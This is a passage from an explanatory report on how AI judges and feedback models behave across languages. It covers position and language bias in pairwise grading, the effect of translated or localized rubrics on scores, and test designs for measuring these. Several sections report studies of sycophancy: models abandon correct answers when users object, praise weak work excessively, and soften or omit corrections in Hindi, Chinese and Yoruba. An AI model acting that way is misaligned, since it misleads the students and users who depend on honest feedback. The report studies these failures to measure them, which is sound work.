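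Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *PRIMEAPE*. On average, their twelve judges favoured the first position more in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French, though the material also differed between languages. A judge with little average bias can still be inconsistent. Qwen3-32B favoured the two positions about equally, but only 68% of its verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped.

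Longer reasoning seems to reduce position bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option of multiple-choice questions through all four positions. When GPT-5.2 reasoned only briefly, its accuracy varied across positions by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy barely changed in its thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering.

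To separate order from language, the tester shows the judge every pair in both orders and counts the four possible combinations of verdicts. This invented example uses 100 answers to the falling-stone question, each paired with its translation:

| | Swahili shown first: picks English | Swahili shown first: picks Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| **English shown first: picks English** | 40 | 30 |
| **English shown first: picks Swahili** | 10 | 20 |

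The judge picked English both times for 40 pairs and Swahili both times for 20. It picked whichever answer came first for 30 pairs and whichever came second for 10. So:

- language preference = (40 − 20) ÷ 100 = 20 points towards English
- order preference = (30 − 10) ÷ 100 = 20 points towards the first answer
- verdicts that changed with order = (30 + 10) ÷ 100 = 40%

A tester who always showed the English answer first would see English win 70 to 30 and overestimate the judge's preference for it. If the Swahili answer always came first, the result would be 50 to 50 and the judge would look neutral. *Fairness or Fluency?* ran GPT-5.1's mixed-language comparisons in only one order to save money, so those results have this weakness.

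To check whether a preference could be due to chance, the tester can divide the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. Here (40 − 20) ÷ √60 is 2.6, above the usual cutoff of 1.96. If the judge can call ties, the tester should separately report the pairs it called a tie in either order.

Equal answers show whether the judge has a preference, but not whether it would choose worse work because of it. For that, the test also needs pairs in which one answer has a planted flaw, such as 4.1 seconds instead of 2.0:

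| Pair | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| An answer and its translation | Tie |
| Correct in English, flawed in Swahili | English |
| Flawed in English, correct in Swahili | Swahili |
| Correct and flawed, both in English | The correct answer |
| Correct and flawed, both in Swahili | The correct answer |

The difference in accuracy between the second and third rows measures the preference for English described in *Fairness or Fluency?*. The last two rows show whether the judge can spot the flaw in each language. As in the earlier test set, half of the originals should be in English and half in Swahili. Length also needs checking, because a translation may be longer than its original. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did so in 60.2%.

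### Why English can win side by side and score lower alone

Zhou and colleagues found that English responses often score lower than their translations when a judge sees one response at a time. That seems to conflict with English winning side by side, but both can be true because the two formats measure different things. A pointwise score depends on how strict the judge is in that language. In a direct comparison, the judge may lean towards the more familiar answer even if it would have scored the other generously. In a simple model:

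score = quality + a

preference for answer 1 = (quality 1 + b₁) − (quality 2 + b₂)

An AI grader can favor a language when it scores answers separately and penalize the same language when it compares answers directly. Suppose a grader has no bias for or against English in either task, but it adds one point to Swahili answers when scoring them separately and subtracts one point when comparing them with English answers. Two answers that each deserve 6 would then score 6 in English and 7 in Swahili, but the English answer would win the direct comparison.

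Irrelevant features other than language do affect pairwise comparison and separate scoring differently. Tripathi and colleagues made the losing response in a pair more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its content. The judges' preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each response separately. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had also found that direct comparison strengthens judges' preferences for superficial features. Neither study varied the language, so applying their results to language is an inference.

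Zhou and colleagues also used different material from *Fairness or Fluency?*, and neither study tested the same answers in both formats. One of the two judges used in both studies, M-Prometheus, gave English relatively high pointwise scores too, so its results may not conflict. But if a judge behaves as in the model, a scholarship panel that uses it to score applications individually and then compare the finalists would favour Swahili in the first round and English in the second.

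### Other possible causes

Besides perplexity, researchers have tested similarity of meaning as an explanation for language preference, though in a different task. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) studied models that cite sources and tend to prefer English ones. For English queries, the English sources the models cited were no closer in meaning to the query than the non-English ones, so similarity cannot fully explain the preference.

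*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* proposed that training data plays a role in reward models but did not vary the data, so this is still conjecture. Manea and colleagues found that accuracy correlated more strongly with the amount of web text in a language (0.56) than with the language's similarity to English (0.46). However, they measured how accurately models match captions to pictures within one language, and a model could do that well and still prefer English in a pair that mixes languages.

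Another untested explanation is that the judge reads one of the languages poorly. A judge that cannot reliably interpret a Yoruba answer may choose the English one because it can check that answer. The planted flaws could be used to test this. If a judge detects them equally well in both languages but still favours English in mixed pairs, poor reading is probably not the cause.

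## Choosing the language of the request and the rubric

If a student asks a chatbot to mark the same scholarship essay out of ten in two separate conversations, once in Spanish and once in English, the marks should match. Schools setting up an AI judge face a similar choice between using one set of English instructions for every student and translating the instructions into each language.

Testing this takes less preparation than comparing languages of the work. The tester needs only one version of each text, so a faulty translation of the work cannot explain a difference in scores. For n texts, the effect of translating the instructions is:

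instruction shift = Σ (score with translated instructions − score with English instructions) ÷ n

The tester still needs to run each prompt several times to measure ordinary variation. In a chat, changing the language of the request usually changes the language of the reply, and may also change the amount of praise.

### One change, four different shifts

In October 2026, Mehrabi and colleagues published by far the largest test. They tried nine prompting strategies with four open models as judges, across 27 languages, four tasks and 13 datasets, and collected 1.07 million scores on a scale from 1 to 5. One strategy is a basic English prompt with a rubric. Another translates the whole prompt into the language of the work being graded. Most of the others keep the prompt in English and add something, such as sample scores or a request to reason step by step.

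The effect sizes are values of η², the share of the variance in scores that a factor explains:

| Factor | All tasks | Summaries | Answers to questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8.7% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Prompting strategy | 1.2% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Interaction of the two | 5.6% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 29.7% |

The strategy row counts only a strategy's average effect over the four judges. If a strategy raises one judge's scores and lowers another's, the average effect is small and the difference appears in the interaction row. In mathematics, the interaction explains about eight times as much variance as the average effect. These figures cover all nine strategies, so they do not isolate the effect of language.

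The comparison between the plain English prompt and the translated one comes closer to doing so. These are the instruction shifts for six of the 19 languages, with the average over the four judges added:

| Language of the work | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 | +0.14 |
| French | +0.20 | +1.24 | −0.68 | −0.74 | +0.01 |
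| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 | −0.27 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.35 |
| Zulu | −0.06 | +0.71 | −0.10 | +0.03 | +0.15 |
| All 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

For Spanish texts, switching to Spanish instructions raised scores by 1.84 points out of 5 with Gemma and lowered them by 0.91 with the smaller Qwen model. The overall average change was 0.05 points, so a tester who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that the language of the instructions doesn't matter.

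Some of these shifts may have little to do with language. Under the plain English prompt, Gemma's scores were far below the other judges', at 2.29 for answers to questions, but they were in the normal range under the other strategies, including those in English. Its rise of 0.83 may therefore have occurred because the plain English prompt worked badly for Gemma. The sample prompts also differ in their instructions. The English one asks the judge to score each criterion and then give an overall score, while the Catalan one calls the judge an expert and asks for a single score.

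Poor translation is another possible cause, since native speakers checked the translated prompts for only some languages. A clumsy Yoruba prompt could explain part of Aya's 2.16-point drop. Poor translation would not explain Aya's loss of 1.19 points in Persian, or the losses of 0.58 to 0.91 points for both Qwen models in Spanish and French, because the paper describes those prompts as verified.

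The rise in Gemma's scores probably made them more accurate, and the fall in Aya's probably made them less accurate, because most of the texts were human-written references that deserved high marks. Human ratings of machine translations into African languages support this. Gemma's correlation with the human ratings was 0.46 with translated instructions, against 0.41 with English instructions that named the language of the work. The two Qwen models also improved by about 0.02 each, while Aya's correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Aya had multilingual training, so such training doesn't guarantee that a judge will handle translated instructions well.

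### Telling the judge to ignore the language

Two studies in the previous section told their judges not to favour a language, but neither ran the judges without that instruction. Mehrabi and colleagues make a rough comparison possible. One of their strategies adds three points to an English prompt: it names the language of the work, asks for the same criteria as for English content, and tells the judge not to penalise work for being in another language. This is the English average minus the average for low-resource languages, with and without the addition:

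| Task | Plain English prompt | With the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Translations (mostly human references) | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Summaries | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Answers to questions | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Mathematics | −0.35 | −0.79 |

The addition made no real difference to translations and summaries. For answers to questions and mathematics, it moved the gap by 0.44 points in favour of low-resource languages. Those languages were already ahead in mathematics, so the addition more than doubled the gap there. Gemma's odd scores under the plain prompt may distort both results, and the mathematics sets are tiny. Even so, the addition can't be relied on to make scores equal.

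The paper nevertheless describes this strategy as the most balanced overall. The strategy's average gap is −0.13, and seven of the other eight strategies are closer to zero. The description would be accurate only if a larger advantage for low-resource languages counted as better balance.

### The evidence for English instructions

English instructions have practical advantages. A school has only one version to maintain, and the prompts are usually shorter in tokens, which makes them cheaper. Liu and colleagues tested whether they also cost accuracy, using Jev, the inexpensive decision model from their November 2026 study. They translated the instructions and criteria into the language of the work and left the work itself unchanged:

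| Task | English instructions | Translated instructions | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking exam answers, balanced accuracy | 89.39% | 89.21% | −0.18 (−0.39 to 0.04) |
| Choosing the better response, accuracy | 67.42% | 67.02% | −0.39 (−1.16 to 0.37) |
| Rating a response from 1 to 5, macro-F1 | 30.80 | 31.32 | +0.53 (−0.65 to 1.72) |

Macro-F1 measures how often the judge gives the same grade as people do, with every grade counting equally. The first row covers 13,684 judgments in 22 languages, and the other two cover eight languages. None of the differences is statistically significant, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average change in accuracy. Translation lengthened the input by 13.5% to 38.6%, depending on the task. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend English instructions by default. The result applies to one judge, Jev, which writes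 no text and so may respond to instructions differently from a chatbot.

In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (May 2026), Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri found an advantage for English criteria. They trained small judge models to grade responses in English, Spanish and Basque, and prepared two versions of the material. In one, they translated everything, including the rubric. In the other, they translated only the original task and the response, and kept the rubric and the rest of the judge's instructions in English.

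On a test set of 500 items that resembled the training data, the judges agreed more closely with the reference scores when they received English criteria. The correlation reached 0.73 for judges also trained with English criteria and 0.56 for those trained with translated criteria. GPT-4o had written each response to deserve a particular score, and that target score, rather than a human mark, served as the reference.

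On a second test set, with 2,000 items that people had scored, most of the advantage in correlation disappeared. These are the mean squared errors on that set, where lower is better:

| | Tested with English criteria | Tested with translated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with English criteria | 4.42 | 5.31 |
| Trained with translated criteria | 2.96 | 3.46 |

English criteria at test time gave smaller errors in both rows. Training with English criteria gave larger errors, because those judges gave too many 1s and 5s. All four results are poor. Even the best, 2.96, means a typical error of √2.96, or 1.7 points on a five-point scale. The experiment is some evidence for using English criteria with judges trained on similar material, but it did not compare the two versions of the criteria on models without such training, which are what most schools would use.

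### What accuracy and correlation can miss

Neither study reports whether average scores rose or fell in each language, and their main measures can stay level when scores shift. Balanced accuracy, for example, is the average of two rates: the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In this invented example, half the answers are right:

| Instructions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy | All answers accepted |
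|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.0% | 88.8% | 89.4% | 50.6% |
| Translated | 95.0% | 83.4% | 89.2% | 55.8% |

Balanced accuracy hardly changes, although the judge now accepts about one more answer in every twenty. The published figures for Jev would look the same whether or not this had happened. Averaging over 22 languages could also hide a change if Jev became more lenient in some languages and stricter in others.

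As with differences between work languages, a constant shift cannot affect pairwise accuracy, and it leaves correlation unchanged too. Squared error is more informative, because:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

A judge that always scores one point too high has a mean squared error of 1, and so does one that scores a point too high half the time and a point too low the other half. Zubiaga and colleagues mention a slight tendency to overestimate scores but do not separate the average shift from the variation around it for each language. Of these studies, only the 1.07-million-score study reports average shifts for each judge and language, and it found large ones.

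### English rubrics for Spanish and Japanese answers

Evidence against English rubrics comes mainly from medicine. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria written by physicians. Meeting a criterion adds points if the criterion describes something desirable and subtracts points if it describes an error. The score is the total divided by the maximum number of positive points.

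In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench to study how the choice of judge affects training. Before the main experiments, they ran exploratory checks in Spanish. English responses to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish responses, and translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the average grade of the Spanish responses. They concluded that comparisons between languages may partly reflect whether the rubric and the response are in the same language, and restricted their evaluation to English prompts.

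The second check changes only the rubric, so it is the most direct test of rubric language among these studies. But the paper gives no numbers or sample sizes for it. A higher grade is also not necessarily more accurate. Spanish responses may have lost points they deserved under the English rubric, or the translated rubric may have been vaguer and easier to satisfy. Physicians who read Spanish would have to grade the same responses to settle that.

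In a larger study, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) machine-translated all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese and had GPT-4.1 reply in Japanese. GPT-4.1 then graded its own replies against the original English criteria. Its overall score was 0.446, compared with 0.479 in the original HealthBench paper. Accuracy fell modestly, from 0.604 to 0.536, while instruction following fell steeply, from 0.631 to 0.395.

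Hisada and colleagues suggest that the judge applied the English criteria too literally and marked down appropriate Japanese replies for phrasing things differently. This is possible, but the study's design cannot rule out other explanations. GPT-4.1 may have followed instructions less well in Japanese, or the translated conversations may have lost details. The original scores also came from a different set of runs, and some of the original conversations were in languages other than English. Grading the same Japanese replies with Japanese criteria would have shown how much of the gap was due to the English rubric.

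The study also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which parts of HealthBench suit Japan. It classed 82% of the conversations as usable without changes, but only 39% of the rubrics. The counts add up to one rubric per conversation, and a rubric has about a dozen criteria, so one unsuitable criterion could be enough to class the whole rubric as needing changes. The share of individual criteria that suit Japan could therefore be higher than 39%. No clinicians checked the classification.

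### Translated criteria and localized criteria

An unsuitable criterion is still unsuitable after a perfect translation. To measure how much this matters, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada et al., November 2026) prepared two Japanese versions of the rubrics for 79 HealthBench conversations. GPT-5.5 translated one version, which has 1,030 criteria, and physicians localized the other, which has 1,022. Eighteen models answered the conversations, and Qwen3.8-27B graded the answers.

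Localization changed overall results very little. The average score rose by 0.027, and only about 14 of the 153 pairs of models changed order. But in 44 of the 79 cases, the conversation was the same in both versions, so the judge could grade exactly the same answers with each rubric. Its verdicts on individual criteria changed much more:

| Change to the criterion | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
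| None (graded again) | 7.3% |
| New translation with the same meaning | 10.7% |
| Adapted to Japanese practice | 25.5% |
| All criteria with any change in wording | 17.7% |

The first row shows ordinary variation. A different translation adds about three percentage points to that variation, and adapting a criterion to Japan adds about 18. The overall score barely moved because some changes raised it and others lowered it.

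One conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, concerns sudden chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 advised the user in Japanese to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalized leaving out aspirin, and 0.84 under the localized rubric. The criterion about calling an ambulance was worth nine points. None of the 54 answers from the 18 models met it when it required the Brazilian numbers, but 48 met it when it required 119.

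Errors like this can leave a ranking of models unchanged, because every model loses the same nine points. The gaps between models are less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 led Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 0.20 with the translated version and by 0.30 with the localized one, though some of that change comes from the conversations, which were also localized. If students' work or advice awaiting approval were scored this way against a fixed threshold, the lost points would cause wrong rejections.

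Physicians also checked the AI judge. Two of them read an existing AI answer to each of 77 conversations and decided whether the answer met each localized criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria (kappa 0.51), and a review panel settled the rest to produce the final labels. Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts matched these labels well, with a balanced F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The physicians' own first verdicts scored 0.86 and 0.90 against the same labels, which they had helped to create.

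These labels show that the judge can apply localized criteria in Japanese about as well as a physician. They don't show that it applies translated criteria less well, because the physicians labelled answers only under the localized version. The evidence against the translated criteria is the physicians' judgment that many of them were wrong for Japan. Both rubrics were in Japanese, so the study also didn't test whether criteria adapted for Japan but written in English, such as "Tells the user to call 119", would have worked equally well.

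### What localization involves

Replacing names is not enough to adapt a rubric to another country. In one case about cough syrup, swapping the foreign product for a Japanese one would have made the rubric penalise a true statement, because the Japanese product has different ingredients, so the physicians had to change the criterion's logic. In a few other cases, the AI draft had inserted the name of a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the relevant service. A quick reader could easily miss such errors because the criterion looks Japanese.

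AI drafts still saved much work. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and proposed a version of each criterion, with citations. Specialists accepted 81% of its proposals, kept the plain translation for another 14% and rewrote 4% from scratch. Two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing where each criterion had come from. At least one reviewer asked for changes to 14% of the plain translations and 5% of the AI proposals. The team budgeted about an hour of physicians' time per conversation and paid the physicians roughly 860,000 yen in total.

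The review also found faults in the original rubrics, which accounted for more than a third of the problems the team corrected. One criterion deducted eight points for telling a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions. Another rubric both rewarded and penalised the same advice about skipping a dose. Part of the difference between the translated and localized scores therefore comes from fixing mistakes that would affect English answers too.

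### A procedure for choosing

Localization and translation are separate decisions, and localization should come first because it changes what the judge rewards.

1. Someone who knows local practice goes through the criteria and marks each one that depends on a law, institution, product, unit, telephone number or custom. Those criteria need localizing, whatever language they are in. Most school mathematics needs little of this beyond notation, while medicine, law and job applications need a lot.
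2. A teacher of the work language rewrites any criteria about spelling, grammar, formality or style and adds examples in that language.
3. The remaining criteria can stay in English, provided that the test below finds no harmful shift. Translation is worth its cost if it brings the judge's marks closer to those of human markers, or if students and teachers need to read the criteria themselves, in which case both versions need checking for equivalent meaning.
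4. The school then uses the same request and rubric for every answer in that language. A student can choose the feedback language, but this choice should not change the instructions that produce the mark.

To check the first step, the tester can grade about 20 good local answers twice with the original criteria and once with the localized ones. The two runs with the original criteria show how often verdicts change by chance. The tester should then read every criterion whose verdicts change more often than that after localization, and every criterion that none of the good answers meets. Looking for criteria that no good answer meets is quick and would have caught the Brazilian telephone numbers.

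The choice between English and translated instructions requires a slightly larger test. Most of the studies above translated the request and rubric together, but a tester can separate their effects by grading the same answers with all four combinations. Suppose a teacher has marked 40 Swahili answers to the falling-stone question, with an average of 5.7 out of 10, and the AI judge gives these invented averages:

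| | English rubric | Swahili rubric |
|---|---|---|
| English request | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Swahili request | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Grading 40 answers five times with each of the four combinations of request and rubric language takes 800 judgments. Comparing only the all-English and all-Swahili prompts would show a shift of 1.4 marks. Comparing all four shows that translating the rubric adds 0.3 marks when the request is in English and 1.2 when it is in Swahili. If the difference in marks between two prompts has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, the 95% margin of error for the average difference over 40 answers is 0.31. The 0.3-mark increase could be chance, but the 1.2-mark increase is well outside that margin.

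Here the English request and rubric give an average close to the teacher's, so neither needs translating. If the teacher's average had been 6.9, the all-Swahili prompt would have been the better choice. The tester should also compare the marks answer by answer and count how many answers pass with one prompt and fail with another. If the school switches to a different model, it has to repeat the test, because the same Spanish instructions that raised Gemma's scores lowered Qwen's.

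## Comparing written criticism and praise across languages

An AI judge can give the same mark in two languages and still give different feedback. Suppose a student shows a chatbot an English draft of a scholarship application and asks for a mark and a critique, once in English and once in Hindi. Both replies give the draft 6 out of 10. The English reply points out a missing answer and warns that the budget doesn't add up and has to be fixed before the student applies. The Hindi reply calls the draft impressive, suggests making the budget a little clearer and doesn't mention the missing answer. A student who reads only the Hindi reply may send in a failing application, and comparing the scores would not reveal the problem.

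### How models correct false statements in five languages

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on wording. It tested how seven models respond when a user's request contains a factual error. The researchers took exam items from MMMLU, the translated question set also used in *Fairness or Fluency?*, and completed each sentence once with its right answer and once with each of its three wrong ones. This produced 179 true and 537 false statements in each of English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

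One type of request asked outright whether a statement was true. In another, a student preparing for an exam wanted search terms or study resources on it, and in a third, a professor wanted academic papers. The student and the professor never asked for a correction, just as the author of a draft doesn't ask about errors they haven't noticed. Gemini 3.5 Flash then labelled phrases in the replies:

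| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | "validates your finding" |

The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to the student and the professor. In 29.4% of replies they mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually putting the positive part first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this most often, in 60.1% of its replies.

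Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 E4B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5) used explicit refutation less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. When models pushed back in those three languages, they usually did so only indirectly. Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi.

The researchers point out that indirect criticism fits common descriptions of Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba speakers as communicating more implicitly. But the extra praise in Hindi runs against earlier research, which found compliments to be frequent in American English and more restrained in South and East Asia. The models' feedback therefore does not simply follow local norms.

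Some of the indirectness may reflect uncertainty. A model that is less reliable in Yoruba should hedge more, so a fairer comparison would use only statements that the model rejects when asked directly in Yoruba. Labelling errors could also contribute. Gemini's labels agreed less with those of native speakers in Yoruba (kappa 0.67) than in English (0.78), although the two Yoruba speakers agreed closely with each other (0.89).

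The wording affected what people believed. In a second experiment, 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even after explicit refutation, they rated the statements inaccurate less than half the time (46.7% in English and 43.8% in German), compared with about 29% after indirect pushback. Readers could easily miss the correction, since replies averaged about 47 lines and the pushback took up only two or three. The study had no Hindi or Yoruba readers, because the models' replies in those languages did not always sound natural.

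### Sycophancy by language

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. Researchers who compare it across languages define it in different ways, which partly explains why they disagree about which languages it is worst in.

Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, measured agreement with opinions. They collected 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism, attributed each one to a friend of the user, and asked three older models for their stance. The models agreed with these shares of the opinions:

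| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

The differences are large, but agreeing with an opinion is not necessarily sycophantic. A model responding in Arabic might take the same side on abortion no matter what the friend thinks. Presenting the model with both an opinion and its opposite would show which explanation is right, because a sycophantic model would agree with both.

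Aldahlawi and colleagues also define "language-exclusive sycophancy", in which a model agrees with an opinion in exactly one language and disagrees or stays neutral in the other five. Chance alone can produce this pattern. A model that agreed at random 10% of the time in each language would show it for about 35% of the opinions (6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵).

Questions with a right answer avoid the first problem. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of two datasets in six languages, then objected to the answers, for instance by saying that most people disagree. They distinguish two kinds of change:

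- true sycophancy, when the model first gave the right answer and then abandoned it
- uninformed deference, when the model first gave a wrong answer and then changed it

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models abandoned these shares of their right answers:

| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
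| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |

Qwen gave in most often in English, even though it was also most accurate in English. When models changed their answers out of uninformed deference, 40% to 45% of the changes ended at the right answer, which limits the harm. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to reason in English before replying, reduced true sycophancy by 13 to 34 percentage points. Telling them to put accuracy first helped Qwen and GPT-5.4 mini but had little effect on Llama.

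The problem may be even worse in low-resource languages. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six small models in 38 languages. They compared the probabilities of two prepared replies, one agreeing with the user and the other disagreeing or refusing, rather than having the models write their own. The agreeing reply was more often the more probable one in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions, than in high-resource languages. The gap ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages.

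One weakness of this method is that the model might give the agreeing reply a higher probability in Khmer just because its wording is more predictable, whatever the user had said. Measuring each reply's probability without the user's message would test for this. The results don't necessarily conflict with Qwen's high rate in English, because Pokharel and Agrawal's six languages are all widely used.

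The content of a request can matter more than its language. Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, gave a small Qwen model 50 prompts in English, in literal Hindi translation and in Hindi adapted to Indian culture. The reported rates imply that the model preferred the sycophantic reply on none of the English prompts, one of the literal translations and eight of the adapted ones. So few prompts provide only weak evidence, but tests that use literal translations may underestimate how much a model flatters real users.

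### Agreeing with a claim is different from overrating a draft

A model that doesn't give in when a user disagrees may still flatter a weak essay. In the sycophancy tests, the user states a view or objects to an answer. A student who submits a draft may do neither, so the model has to find the faults itself. The same model could insist to a user who objects that the stone takes 2.0 seconds to fall, and still tell a student who wrote 4.1 that the answer is excellent.

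Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured praise separately from agreement. For each kind of praise (of the person, the effort or the result), they calculate:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted, or zero if the result is negative

How much praise a piece of work deserves depends on how good it is compared with what one would expect of that user, so a five-year-old deserves more for simple arithmetic than an engineer does. One study found excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude's rate was 0.3% for chemistry questions but 41.9% for moral reasoning, so essays and personal statements probably carry more risk of excessive praise than physics answers. The study did not compare languages, and none of the sycophancy rates above show how praise differs between them.

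### Misconceptions and feedback in 2025

The 2025 education study by Gupta and colleagues came closer to classroom feedback. They gave six models a mathematics question with a student's wrong answer and asked them to choose the misconception behind it from four options. In another task, the models chose the comment that a teacher had written for that answer. Telugu was one of the weakest languages:

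| Task and model | English | Telugu, with English instructions | Telugu, with Telugu instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception, GPT-4o | 97.6% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Misconception, Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 35.5% |
| Comment, GPT-4o | 53.4% | 45.2% | 13.9% |
| Comment, Mistral Large | 48.5% | 34.0% | 15.5% |

Some results are below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often picked the comment meant for students who had answered correctly, on the grounds that it gave the most information. The comment task therefore partly measured whether a model interpreted it as the researchers intended.

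The study also had models tutor a weaker model that played the student. GPT-4o gave away the answer too early in 2.5% of the English conversations, 32.5% of the Czech ones and 40.5% of the Telugu ones. The student model may have needed more help in Czech and Telugu, which would make the tutor look worse. All six models are well behind those of late 2026, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. No later study appears to have repeated the tasks in several languages with current models.

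### Is equal bluntness the right goal?

Criticism that sounds normal in German may sound rude in another language, and a polite Japanese comment may sound vague in a literal English translation. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave their measure adjustable because norms of praise differ between cultures. Judgments also vary within a country. When two experienced American teachers judged whether praise was excessive, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.58.

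Blunter wording may not work better in every language. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, the only replies that significantly corrected Chinese speakers' beliefs affirmed something first and then pushed back indirectly. This is weak evidence about Chinese readers in general, because the Chinese participants were crowdworkers and more highly educated than the English and German ones, but it is still a reason not to impose one style on every language.

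A better goal is for readers of each critique to come away with the same understanding of what is wrong with the draft, which faults matter most and what to do next. A critique can follow local custom by describing a wrong budget more gently, but it should still mention the budget and make clear that a fatal error has to be fixed. The tester can check this by asking native speakers to read a critique and list the faults in the order they would fix them. If English readers put the budget first and Hindi readers put it last, the critiques differ in substance as well as tone.

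### Separating tone from substance

Friendly wording is not a reliable sign of useful content. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, asked eight models for advice on 600 problems with colleagues, friends, partners and family. In one condition, the models answered in one of 12 languages and the researchers translated the answers into English. In the other, the models answered in English while role-playing as a native speaker of that language.

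The role-played advice used more positive and supportive words but was less concrete and gave less help with planning. When the models had to choose an action, role-playing also made them favour confronting the other person over less direct approaches. The study did not compare either kind of advice with that of real speakers, but it shows that a tester can't learn how a model criticises work in Korean by asking it to reply in English as a Korean speaker.

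The language of a request might also change which faults a model looks for. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), models told that a student was learning English focused on grammar and form at the expense of argument and reasoning. A Hindi request about an English draft could imply that the writer is learning English, though the study did not test this.

Substance is easier to compare across languages than tone. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation* (a different team from that of the education study), proposed a method they call translate-then-evaluate. They put the same 150 factual questions to 12 models in English and 30 other languages, translated the replies into English, and had another model split each reply into separate claims. They then calculated:

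- precision = share of claims in the translated reply that the English reply supports
- recall = share of claims in the English reply that the translated reply supports
- consistency = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an English critique names eight faults and a Hindi one names five, four of them shared, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and consistency is 0.62. GPT-4o had the highest average consistency, at 0.68, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, at 0.32. Translation caused little of the inconsistency. When the team translated English replies into ten other languages and back, consistency with the originals was between 0.86 and 0.94. A tester also needs to compare two separate English replies to the same question, since those would also differ.

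When applied to critiques, the method treats the English reply as the standard, so a real fault that appears only in the Hindi critique counts as an inconsistency. Translation can also change the tone. The German speakers in *Pushback in a Haystack* rejected some labels that were based on English translations. For example, they did not read *praxisnah* as praise, although its translation, "practical", looks like a compliment. Translated critiques are therefore suitable for counting faults, but judging praise and severity requires people who can read the original.

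### A test with planted errors

No published experiment appears to have given a model one flawed draft, requested critiques in several languages, and counted the faults named in each. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) ran a similar test in English only, scoring whether each model identified and repaired 39 known grammar errors in 15 sentences.

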